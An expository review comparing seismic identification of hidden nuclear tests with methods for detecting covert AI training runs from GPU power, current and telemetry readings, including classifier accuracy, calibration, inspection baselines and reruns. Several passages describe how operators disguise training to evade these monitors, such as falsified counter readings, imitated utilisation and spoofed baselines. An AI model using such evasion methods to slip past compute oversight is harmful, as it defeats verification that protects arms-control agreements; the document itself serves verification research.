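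The classifier for everyday use splits the decision between two forests. The first uses every feature to classify a job as machine learning or something else. If the job is machine learning, the second classifies it as training or inference, without using the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed. Those levels depend as much on the chip as on the job, since a large chip running inference can draw more power than a small one that is training. The split also avoids an error that a single three-way forest can make. If that forest gives a job a 35 percent chance of being training, 25 percent of being inference and 40 percent of being something else, its top answer is "something else", although the job is 60 percent likely to be machine learning.

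On one desktop computer, they also compared the chip's power counter with a meter at the wall socket. Over 13 undisguised jobs, including an idle baseline, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The counter therefore tracked real changes in power well on this machine, whose owner had no reason to falsify the readings.

### Moving to a new model of chip

A verifier may have to monitor chips that it has never used itself. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on a single consumer GPU and tested it on datacentre chips, its accuracy often fell below 50 percent. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when they trained on one model of datacentre chip and tested on another.

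Training on eight chip models and testing on the ninth worked far better. The classifier then got every window right on eight of the nine, and on the other, the B200, it scored 99.4 percent according to the paper's text and 99.8 percent according to its table. These scores are higher than the overall 98.2 percent, probably because the test left out the disguised jobs. Training on a variety of chips evidently keeps the forest from relying on the quirks of any one chip. But the ninth chip will have run many of the same programs as the other eight, so the test is little evidence of how well the classifier would work with new programs on new chips.

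### Deliberately disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training as something else and then retraining the classifier on the results. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every further use of it. To test it on new disguises, they grouped the disguises into 20 families and held back each family in turn from the classifier's training data.

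Detection averaged 95.2 percent for the 18 families devised without using the classifier's inner workings, and was at least 99.6 percent for the four that spread training over several GPUs. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked, and detection fell to 87 percent and 43 percent for the two families in that round. The average over all 20 families was 92.2 percent.

An average overstates the classifier's performance, because an evader would choose the best disguise available. Detection was below 90 percent for five of the 20 families, and the lowest rate among the 18 was 59 percent. The multi-GPU result is more encouraging, since any large training run needs many chips. However, Rahman and Tajdari devised those four families before they gave the evader knowledge of the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure what a well-informed operator of many GPUs could do.

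### Older classifiers and heavier instruments

Operators of shared supercomputers have long sorted jobs by their readings, mainly to schedule work better and find faults. Common scientific programs have recognisable signatures. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides a labelled set of 3,430 jobs from a working cluster for others to practise on. Every labelled job was training a neural network, and the task was to say which of 26 networks was running. The dataset therefore doesn't show that classifiers can separate machine learning from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that they can.

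Each record contains 3,780 numbers: seven GPU readings taken nine times a second for 60 seconds. The method that usually worked best reduced these to 28 numbers, one for how much each reading varied and one for how each pair of readings varied together. Using those 28 numbers, a random forest identified the right network 93 percent of the time from a minute in the middle of a job, but only 82 percent from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suspect that the first minute is harder because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. A verifier would be wise to use readings from after this startup period.

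Their scores may also be somewhat too high. Many of the 3,430 jobs used several GPUs, so the dataset has more than 17,000 GPU records. If the split between training and test data ignored which job a record came from, the forest could have been trained on one GPU's record and tested on another from the same job.

Covert cryptomining was an early case in which someone had a reason to hide the computing. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal and colleagues, 2019) used hardware performance counters (the HPC of the title), which tally events inside a processor. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners could escape detection by limiting their mining, but would lose some profit. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes another drawback, that reading the counters requires administrator access to the machine.

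More detailed counters don't guarantee a better answer, and reading them can slow a job greatly. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 24 counters for each small program that runs on the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari report that this identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. A one-hour job would then take between 13 and 54 hours. *Wave* distinguishes among kinds of inference, so its accuracy can't be compared with the 98.2 percent for telling training from everything else. The slowdowns can be compared, and *Wave*'s is too large for a commercial service.

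### When the readings might be false

All the results so far assume that the counter readings are accurate. Software on the owner's machine reads the counters, and an owner under suspicion could make it return false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on hardware they did not build, which would protect the readings, sign them on their way to the verifier and secure the monitoring program.

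*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what a verifier could learn without trusting the chip or its host. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers. Other work on the chip slows the answers by competing for its resources. Puzzles made of matrix multiplications are slowed most by work on the chip's matrix units, which do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI.

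They also placed a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100's memory and, at random moments, requested a calculation that needed it. When the data had been moved to the host computer's memory, the answer came more than 350 milliseconds late. A large language model could not fit beside the block and forced part of it out, which the delay revealed. On an 80-gigabyte chip, the block leaves only 20 gigabytes for the owner's work.

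These probes can show that a GPU is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training a model. Monfared and colleagues tested them alongside language models that were answering prompts. They did not compare inference with training, and they left measuring error rates to later work.

A verifier can also bring its own instrument. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they used one forest to recognise AI work and another to separate training from inference. None of their features depends on the size of the current.

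Tested on language models that it had not seen, the classifier was right 97 percent of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.955. The F1 of a class is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flags for that class that are correct and R is the share of its members that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, here training, inference and non-AI work. It is a useful check because 510 of the 930 recordings were training. A program that answered "training" every time would be right 55 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.24.

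Accuracy changed little when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, so the high sampling rate was mostly unnecessary. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update. Memory limits the speed of this step, so the current dips briefly, and nothing like it happens in inference.

The study tested four kinds of disguise, again leaving each one out of the training data in turn. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of recordings for three of them and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a test for the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. Both this study and the earlier one found at least one disguise that a classifier often missed when trained without examples of it.

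### Checking declared work instead of looking for training

If classifiers struggle with unfamiliar disguises, a verifier could use a method that needs no examples of them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (November 2026) trained a monitor only on work that the operator had declared, and treated anything unlike it as suspicious. The monitor was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual window of readings ends up alone after few splits and gets a high anomaly score.

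Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model of 168 million weights. A monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored above a threshold. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. There were no alarms during the 28 minutes of inference, but after t hours without an alarm, the 95 percent upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/t per hour. The true rate during inference could therefore still be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour on a single GPU.

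An alarm here shows only that the chip did undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. That is correct if an agreement requires operators to declare everything, but the monitor would be of little use in a cloud where customers run whatever they like.

The choice of reference recordings greatly affects how well the monitor works. When the reference contained only the writing of answers, the monitor was in alarm nearly all the time the chip was idle. Kimpson then left idle recordings out of the examples of normal work used to train the forest, but used them to set the threshold. Their high scores pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so a verifier who judged it by false alarms would have thought it was working perfectly.

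Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings. One, whose training data included disguised jobs, labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 percent of windows but missed one hidden training run completely. Both studies used the same model of GPU, so differences in the programs or the recording equipment must have caused these errors. They are the best reason to be cautious about the near-perfect transfer between chips in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, where the programs were largely the same.

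### From eight chips to a large cluster

No published study seems to have tested a training classifier on a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari never used more than one server with eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They tested only Nvidia chips, not Google's, Amazon's, AMD's or Huawei's. They also left out services that answer many users at once, which is what an operator with something to hide would most plausibly claim to be running. They expect large runs to be easy to recognise because the chips communicate so much. The good multi-GPU results support this, but links inside one server differ from a network between thousands of servers.

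Proposed limits apply to the total arithmetic in a run, but a classifier that labels each chip correctly doesn't show which chips belong to the same run or how much work they have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) addresses the amount of work by deriving an upper bound on the hidden computation that a given power record could contain.

The closest thing to a test on a large cluster is a simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modelled the power draw of a whole site and searched it for the rhythm of training steps. Real steps vary in length, so the rhythm drifts. A search for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of training records when the rhythm was steady but only 59 percent when it typically drifted by 0.1 Hz.

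Their program follows the drift. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame, and looks for the best path through them:

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(j, k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ].

Here k_j is the index of the frequency chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of its strength relative to that frame's median. The second sum penalises jumps in frequency. A strong, slowly moving line gets a high V, while random fluctuations don't, because following them from frame to frame incurs too large a penalty.

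With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training records, even with a large drift. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. The meters at Meta's 150 MW site log only every few seconds, so a verifier would have to install faster ones. The most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute records. The program still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

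Several assumptions favour the verifier, including that one job accounted for 90 percent of the computing load at its peak and that no large batteries or other equipment between the chips and the meter completely flattened the power draw. The program also detects any steady rhythm in the searched range, whether or not training caused it, so Kimpson and colleagues expect some bulk inference to trigger it.

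They took the training part of the model from published measurements, but had to devise the inference part and did not check it against real records. The training part has passed only a rough comparison with public power records, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary.

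## Calibration with events and workloads of known type

Most methods for identifying explosions or training runs need labelled examples, such as the inference records that Kimpson, Baker and Graham lacked for their simulation. An analyst measures some quantity for events or jobs of known type, checks how well it separates the two kinds, and sets a threshold between them. If the examples differ from the cases a monitor will meet, the threshold may be wrong and the published error rates won't apply.

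Examples that resemble one another are also worth less than their number suggests. If N examples fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, they are worth about

N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent examples. Take 1,000 explosions at five test sites, 200 at each, with a ρ of 0.1 because explosions at one site share the same rock and similar wave paths. N_eff is then 1,000/20.9, or about 48. Another 1,000 explosions at the same five sites would raise it only to 49.

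### The record of nuclear tests

Countries have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, roughly three quarters of them underground. Most took place at a few sites, such as those in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Bowers and Selby quote a warning from the seismologist Alan Douglas that recordings of these explosions are "not some random sample from a population of possible signals". He concluded that statistical comparisons with earthquakes might be unreliable.

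The countries that carried out these tests also had different aims from a country trying to hide one. They buried most devices deep enough to contain the radioactivity, but gave little thought to whether seismometers would detect the explosion or whether it would mark the surface. There is no undisputed example of a test hidden to evade a test ban. In September, the US nuclear security agency repeated the American finding that China carried out a muffled test in June 2020 (NNSA, 2026). Even if that finding is correct, the event can't serve as a labelled example while the finding is disputed.

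The Nevada tests are among the best documented. *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions* (Taylor, 1995) describes 233 explosions there and 130 earthquakes in the western United States, recorded by four stations around the test site. Single discriminants misclassified between a few percent and 40 percent of events at individual stations, and up to 25 percent when researchers averaged over the network. These rates exclude events with no usable measurement, typically 25 to 50 percent of the total.

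A few explosions consistently failed a test that compared low-frequency with high-frequency energy in the Lg wave. They had been buried deeper than containment required. A country hiding a nuclear test might also bury it deeper than necessary, so these exceptions may be a better guide to a secret test than the ordinary explosions that make up most of the dataset.

Taylor also warns about patterns that come from the choice of examples. If all the earthquakes in a dataset were below mb 4 and all the explosions above it, magnitude alone would seem to separate them perfectly. A rule based on that pattern would misclassify any nuclear test below mb 4 as an earthquake.

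### The Joint Verification Experiment

To estimate an explosion's size from its magnitude, seismologists also need past explosions of known yield. The relationship depends on the site, as these commonly used formulas show:

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has an mb of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to it would give a yield of more than 460 kilotons, mainly because the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the P wave than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk does.

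Such an error could lead to a false accusation, because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty was still unratified in 1987. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a dispute over verification was delaying ratification, and the two governments decided to settle it with a set of experiments.

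American and Soviet teams measured the yield of an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and of a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that tracks how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. In a statement on the day of the second explosion, it called the method effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The two sides then agreed on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

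The experiment gave seismologists one explosion at each site whose time, place and yield both countries had measured. Foreign scientists had to visit both sites, which were highly secret, to make this possible. The experiment did not test discrimination, since everyone knew that both events were nuclear explosions.

### Calibrating the rest of the world

Most regions have no nuclear tests to calibrate with, but many have earthquakes. In *Empirical Observations of Earthquake-Explosion Discrimination Using P/S Ratios*, Walter, Matzel and colleagues (2007) calibrate each station with earthquakes alone. After correction for path and magnitude, ordinary earthquakes have values near zero, and explosions should stand out. Where past earthquakes are also scarce, the IDC's experimental scheme uses a global average, so its path correction is least reliable in poorly understood regions.

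Where there are no nuclear data, data from chemical explosions can partly substitute. Walter and colleagues propose using industrial blasts for this. In 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical charges near Semipalatinsk, partly to learn how well high-frequency waves travelled there and how chemical explosions differed from nuclear ones and from earthquakes.

Mine blasts are far more common, but they are imperfect substitutes for a bomb because miners usually fire many charges in sequence and close to the surface. *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, a study of artillery and missile strikes, describes a similar problem. Formulas from underground test sites can fit surface explosions badly because less of the energy enters the ground. The researchers instead used a catalogue of land explosions with known yields, which gave only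 an upper and a lower limit for each magnitude.

### Explosions set off for research

American laboratories have also set off explosions to produce labelled data. The Source Physics Experiment began in Nevada in 2010, mainly to find out how explosions generate S waves. Researchers used a borehole in water-saturated granite for the first phase and one in dry, loose sediment for the second, to compare hard and weak rock. *The Source Physics Experiment on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions* reports that the charges in each phase varied in size and depth. Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?* reports that the second phase consisted of four explosions, the last of which took place in 2019.

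The instruments also recorded natural earthquakes, but these happened at different depths and places from the explosions. Researchers could correct for those differences only imperfectly.

The third phase, the Rock Valley Direct Comparison, should remove most of that problem. In 1993 a series of unusually shallow earthquakes occurred in Rock Valley, in the south of the Nevada site. The largest had a magnitude of 3.7, and eleven more above magnitude 2 followed at depths of 1 to 3 km. Seismologists know these depths well because they installed extra stations early in the series. When they compared the earthquakes with nearby nuclear tests, they found gaps in their ability to tell the two apart (Snelson and Abbott, 2023, *The Rock Valley Direct Comparison Experiment*).

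The new explosions will take place at nearly the same positions as those earthquakes, and the same stations will record them. Waves from both will follow almost the same path, so any difference between the recordings should come from the source. *SPE Rock-valley-direct-comparison Chemical Explosions*, an abstract on simulating the ground motion near the charges, gives the planned sizes as equivalent to 1 ton of TNT at a depth of 1.8 km and 10 tons at 1.7 km.

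The explosions had not yet taken place at the end of August 2026. Smith, Gochenour and colleagues (2026) report in *Observations of Seismicity in the Rock Valley Fault Zone, Southern NNSS* that drilling in 2025 brought up a continuous rock core to a depth of 2 km. The team then equipped the hole with a string of geophones and an optical fibre that senses ground motion. These instruments have already recorded earthquakes that started above the geophones, which confirms that earthquakes there can be less than 2 km deep. The regional catalogue lists about 32,000 earthquakes at the Nevada site since 2000, but most are aftershocks of a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in 1992.

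Great depth makes the comparison with earthquakes cleaner, but it also makes the explosions unlike past nuclear tests. A common rule for containing radioactivity is to bury a device at a depth of about 120 metres multiplied by the cube root of its yield in kilotons. For the larger Rock Valley charge, at 10 tons, the rule gives 26 metres, and the charge will be at about 65 times that depth. The Nevada explosions that one discriminant consistently misclassified were also unusually deep. Walter and colleagues point out that, under Fisk's conjecture, the usual P-to-S frequencies would work poorly for much smaller or deeper explosions. If the Rock Valley explosions look like earthquakes, researchers will have to work out whether depth or size was responsible.

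Chemical and nuclear explosions of equal yield produce similar signals when the charge fits tightly in the rock, and both seem to scale with yield in the same way. But a small charge at an ordinary depth may not reproduce the spall above a larger explosion, as Bowers and Selby note, because gravity does not scale. By the containment rule, a 1-ton charge lies at 12 metres and a 1-kiloton charge at 120, so the smaller one has only a tenth of the weight of rock above it.

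NNSA set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to provide data on muffled, or decoupled, tests. It plans to use the readings to check its models and refine its detection software.

### Outlier detection and North Korea's first test

If a region has no explosion history at all, analysts can describe its earthquakes and look for events that don't fit. This method, called outlier detection, needs no examples of explosions. Suppose an analyst measures d discriminants for each event. Let x be the list of values for a new event, μ the list of averages for past earthquakes, and Σ the matrix that describes how the earthquake values vary and correlate. The distance of the new event from the earthquakes is then given by

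D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With one discriminant, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two normally distributed discriminants, calibrated on many past earthquakes, 1 percent of earthquakes have a D² above 9.2. An event 2.5 standard deviations from the average on each of two uncorrelated discriminants has a D² of 12.5, so the analyst flags it. The analyst would not have flagged it on either discriminant alone, because the 1 percent limit for a single discriminant is 2.58 standard deviations. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, D² would fall to 8.3 and the analyst would not flag the event.

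The method also needs enough earthquakes. With 100, the 1 percent limit for two discriminants is about 9.9. With only 10, the averages and correlations are so uncertain that the limit rises to about 21, and the event with a D² of 12.5 no longer exceeds it.

An outlier is only an unusual event, which could be a mine blast, a rockburst or a strange earthquake. Without examples of explosions, nobody can calculate what share of them outlier detection misses. Bowers and Selby find the method attractive for choosing which events in regions of interest deserve a special study. They also describe statistical methods that start with outlier detection and move towards an ordinary two-group comparison as explosion data become available.

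North Korea's nuclear test of 9 October 2006 was a real trial of calibration without past explosions. The nearest earthquakes available to Walter and colleagues for comparison were about 100 km away on either side. After they used earthquakes alone to correct for the paths the waves took, the P-to-S ratio between 6 and 8 Hz clearly separated the test from the earthquakes at both stations they used. The early magnitude line, based on explosions elsewhere, did much worse on the same event.

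The corrections needed care because some of the waves crossed the Sea of Japan, where the crust carries Lg poorly. The earthquake with more of its path under the sea had a stronger Sn. An analyst who measured only Lg could have mistaken the effect of the path for a sign of an explosion.

The result is encouraging because a method calibrated only on earthquakes worked in a new place. But it was a single test, North Korea had announced it, and the researchers already knew it was an explosion when they chose what to compare. Outlier detection has not yet identified a test that the country responsible denied and other evidence later confirmed.

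### Labelled computing jobs

Labelled computing jobs are much easier to produce than labelled explosions, because a researcher can start a program and record the readings. But the datasets so far are small, and none comes from a cluster close in size to those an agreement would cover.

| Dataset | Year | Labelled material | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 2022 | 3,430 jobs, all of them training | A shared supercomputer |
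| Rahman and Tajdari | 2026 | 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work | Up to 8 GPUs of nine models |
| Vercellino and colleagues | 2026 | Standard AI benchmarks | Up to 64 H100s |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 2026 | 930 recordings, about 1.3 hours in total | One H200 |
| Kimpson | 2026 | 23.4 hours of current readings | One H200 |

Rahman and Tajdari's dataset covers the widest range of chips and programs. It amounts to about 117 GPU-hours, as much computing as 30,000 H100s do in 14 seconds. The runs took about 65 hours of clock time in total and averaged less than three minutes each. A large training run lasts for weeks and includes checkpoints, chip failures and restarts that such short runs can't contain.

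The 1,404 runs also came from a modest number of different programs, with 34 for ordinary training, 59 for disguised training, 40 for inference and fewer than 20 for everything else. Each program ran about nine times on average. If errors on runs of the same program had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information as 270 independent examples.

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, repeating the entire collection of small runs would cost about $350. A single labelled run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take some 70 million GPU-hours and cost around $200 million, so a verifier couldn't produce its own examples at that size. It would need readings from the companies that already carry out such runs, but they treat measurements from whole facilities as trade secrets.

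### Why labels for computing go out of date

The granite under Semipalatinsk has not changed since 1988, so recordings from that year are still useful. Seismic calibration can deteriorate when a station moves or an instrument is replaced, but seismologists usually know when that happens and can compare old and new readings.

Data centres change much faster. Rahman and Tajdari's chips use designs that Nvidia introduced between 2020 and 2024, and buyers have since moved on to newer ones. Software changes matter just as much. Power smoothing, separate machines for prefill and decode, and hybrid models have each altered the power or traffic patterns that a classifier might use. A classifier trained before such a change may rely on a difference that no longer exists. Kimpson found large errors when he applied Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to other programs on the same model of GPU, so a change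 of software alone can make a classifier unreliable.

Scher and Thiergart expect methods based on outside measurements of chips to depend heavily on the current way of building AI, which relies on long initial training of large language models. They think inspecting code or rerunning jobs would probably remain useful if that changed. Both could also supply new labels for outside measurements.

### Recording approved jobs under inspection

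In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, an inspector gets temporary access to the code at a data centre. The operator runs its most common permitted jobs, such as inference on its popular models, while the inspector checks the code and records power draw, network activity and other readings as a baseline. The inspector then gives up access to the code and only checks that later readings stay close to the baseline. If the readings drift, or if the operator makes a major change, the inspector reviews the code again.

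This is outlier detection with approved jobs in place of earthquakes. Its main advantage is that the baseline includes the operator's own chips, software and models, so the classifier doesn't have to generalize from a researcher's eight GPUs to somebody else's cluster. Scher and Thiergart think the method could be ready in less than two years.

The Joint Verification Experiment also relied on brief access to a secret site to calibrate measurements. One visit to Semipalatinsk could serve for decades, however, while a computing baseline expires with the next major update. Suppose important changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month, and inspections take place every T months. If each change makes the baseline useless, the share of time without a valid baseline is

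1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With one important change a month and an inspection every three months, the baseline is out of date 68 percent of the time. Weekly inspections would reduce that to about 11 percent, but an inspector who reads the code every week has nearly permanent access to it. Operators might accept this more readily if the inspectors belonged to a neutral party or lived on site with restricted communication to their home country, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

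The baseline also has to cover everything the operator normally does. Kimpson's monitor stopped working when its examples of normal work left out idle periods. A real service has quiet nights, sudden peaks, software tests and failed machines, and an inspector who stayed for a week would probably see only some of them.

Allowing for all this variation leaves room for cheating. If 5 percent of a cluster of 30,000 H100s could do undeclared work within the tolerance around the baseline, those 1,500 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 days at the speed assumed earlier. One proposed agreement would prohibit training above that level.

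The label may be wrong, since the inspector might struggle to confirm that the code on the screen is the code running on the chips. If the operator showed an inference program while the chips were training, the inspector would record the signature of training as normal. That baseline would be worse than none, because every later violation would match it.

### Rerunning declared jobs on a trusted cluster

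Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier rerun randomly chosen segments of the prover's declared jobs on a separate cluster, to check whether the declared code and data produce the declared results. For training, a segment is the work between two consecutive checkpoints. The verifier can also measure power and data traffic during the rerun and compare them with readings from the original job. The verifier counts chip-hours as explained if their readings match a confirmed job, then looks for any unexplained chip-hours.

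The method requires deeper access than a visiting inspector does, because the prover has to hand over code, data and model weights. Both parties therefore guard the cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the chips so that it can trust the results, while the prover supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building. An inspector who reads the code might remember ideas from it, whereas a trusted cluster's output could be limited to whether a declaration was correct.

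Reruns would probably be practical for collecting signatures but slow as a full check. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 segments and 1 percent of them are false. Repeating 300 segments would find at least one false segment 95 percent of the time. On a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s, this would take about 87 days, roughly as long as the original run on 30,000 chips. A single segment would take seven hours, and a few segments might be enough to record how the job behaves.

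The recorded behaviour may still differ from the original, because 1,000 chips exchange data in a different pattern from 30,000. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could save money by copying only single pods of the prover's hardware. That should work for the power draw of a chip or a server, but a single pod can't reproduce delays that arise only when hundreds of pods wait for one another. The verifier would have to calculate those delays, and Baker and colleagues say that predicting a job's physical signature from its code and cluster design is an open problem.

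The trusted cluster needs chips similar to the prover's. If the prover's country also made the chips, they might contain hidden functions that change the readings during a test. The verifier could ask for a version of the code that runs on its own hardware and check that the results agree, but the power readings from different hardware would not be comparable. Simulating the prover's chips in software would avoid the hidden functions, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it would take around 10,000 times as much computation, which rules out all but very small tests.

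Even an honest prover's job may not repeat exactly, since the order in which chips add numbers can vary. Baker and colleagues think this variation can be eliminated with little overhead for inference. For training, they cite experiments in which it was small compared with the signs of cheating. A dishonest prover could submit code that does the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected power pattern, freeing chips for other work. Baker and colleagues don't know how practical this would be and recommend testing it.

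The two methods could support each other. Rerunning a few segments on a small trusted cluster could confirm that the code shown to an inspector produces the results the original cluster delivered. The inspector's recordings would include the full-scale behaviour that the small cluster can't reproduce. This is still a plan, because nobody has reported a baseline from a frontier cluster or a rerun on hardware that two rival states guard together.

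## Which signatures the operator can change

Labelled examples help only if later cases resemble them, and the monitored party may be able to make later cases look different. A country that tests a bomb makes a few decisions beforehand, but after the detonation the rock determines which waves leave the site. A company that runs a computer cluster writes the software that produces its signals and can change it at any time.

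### What a nuclear tester can choose

A tester chooses the location, depth, rock and yield of an explosion. All four affect the seismic record, and some choices make the explosion harder to identify. For example, P-to-S ratios are less consistent for explosions in porous rock, and a few unusually deep Nevada explosions kept failing a test that worked on the others. Muffling or masking an explosion mainly makes it harder to detect.

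But no choice of site or depth can make an explosion slip like a fault. Slip changes no volume, so it adds nothing to the sum of the diagonal entries of the moment tensor. If an explosion of strength E sets off fault slip of strength F, the combined source has

M₁₁ + M₂₂ + M₃₃ = 3E + 0 = 3E,

however strong the slip is. The isotropic share, k = E/(E + F), does fall, to 0.33 when the slip is twice as strong as the explosion. Slip can therefore bury the explosion's waves under larger ones, as it seems to have done with the Rayleigh waves from India's 1998 test, but it can't remove them. A tester could hardly count on it either, because Rayleigh waves reversed in every direction were rare among the Soviet tests at Shagan River.

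A country also can't rehearse a test in private, because it has to set off an explosion to find out how one looks on foreign seismometers, and those seismometers record the rehearsal too. A cluster's operator can rehearse in private by running a job, reading its own meters and trying again the same afternoon.

### What a cluster operator can change

Engineers already alter most computing signals for ordinary reasons. Power smoothing flattens the swings in electricity use, and low-communication training cuts the traffic between groups of chips. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a job uses, also changes with the software. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a series of improvements that raised the output of the programs that generate text during training from 881 to 2,949 tokens a second. Arithmetic utilisation rose from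 0.30 to 1.01 percent, and the use of memory bandwidth from 12.9 to 43.2 percent. These changes were not meant to hide anything, but a classifier trained on the old readings would have received new ones more than three times as high.

Scher and Thiergart considered which signals could distinguish training from other work when the operator is a state that wants to deceive. The table shows their rating of how feasible it would be to check each signal and their view of how easily an operator could imitate permitted work.

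| Signal | Why training might stand out | Judgement of Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between servers | Gradients are much larger than text | High feasibility; imitation could be difficult if the limits are well designed |
| Power swings across many chips | The chips start, save and exchange data together | Imitation probably costs little performance |
| Utilisation | Training often keeps the arithmetic units busier | Medium feasibility; imitation might add about 20% to the cost |
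| Power draw | It roughly follows utilisation | Medium feasibility; similar problems to utilisation |
| Changes to weights in memory | Training keeps rewriting the weights | Medium feasibility; method and reliability unclear |
| Number of chips | Large runs occupy thousands of chips for many days | Low feasibility, because one state may control every job |
| Numerical precision | Some people think training needs more precise numbers | Low feasibility, because some large runs use low precision |

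These ratings date from 2024, and the one for traffic now looks generous. Since then, systems that send a model's stored intermediate results between machines have raised the traffic of some inference to the level of training. Scher and Thiergart's rating still makes sense for a cap on bandwidth, which doesn't depend on recognising the traffic.

The 20 percent extra cost of disguising utilisation is an illustrative figure. If training normally runs at utilisation u₁ and has to look like work at a lower utilisation u₂, it needs u₁/u₂ times as many chip-hours. An extra cost of 20 percent corresponds to a drop from 40 to about 33 percent. In another example, Scher and Thiergart put training at 40 percent and inference at 20, which doubles the cost. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the price assumed earlier, the extra cost would be about $40 million in the first case and $200 million in the second.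 Companies rarely publish the utilisation of their services, so it is hard to say which case is more realistic. Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford either, but they are unsure whether it could control the readings precisely enough.

Imitation is harder if inspectors have recorded a baseline from the operator's own approved jobs, because the imitation must then match one particular job on several instruments at once, rather than just resemble inference in general.

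### Does energy give training away?

Some part of the signature might be beyond the operator's control. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is, because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. For a model with N weights that processes D tokens, the number of operations C is about

2ND for inference and 6ND for training.

An operator could avoid the extra operations only by giving up the weight updates, and then the model would learn nothing.

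A power meter doesn't record the number of tokens processed, D. Training a model with 70 billion weights on one trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ operations, and so does running it on three trillion tokens. An H100 that draws 700 watts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second uses 1.75 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, so the meter would show about 200 megawatt-hours for either job.

What energy does provide is an upper limit on the amount of computing of any kind. If E is the energy used and e is the least energy the chips need per operation, then

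C ≤ E / e.

One proposed agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. At its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, so H100s that have used less than 194 megawatt-hours can't have reached that limit. This rules out very little at a large site, because 10,000 H100s at full power use that much energy in 28 hours. A number format that needs half the energy per operation would cut the time needed to reach the limit to 14 hours.

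The total is more useful if the verifier also knows how much work the operator has declared. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, power meters provide an estimate of all the computing at a site, and the declared jobs have to add up to it. Suppose an operator declares that 30,000 H100s are serving the 70-billion-weight model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, they could process 86 million tokens a second when serving the model, but only 29 million when training it. If a trustworthy count showed 29 million tokens served a second, two thirds of the computing would be unexplained.

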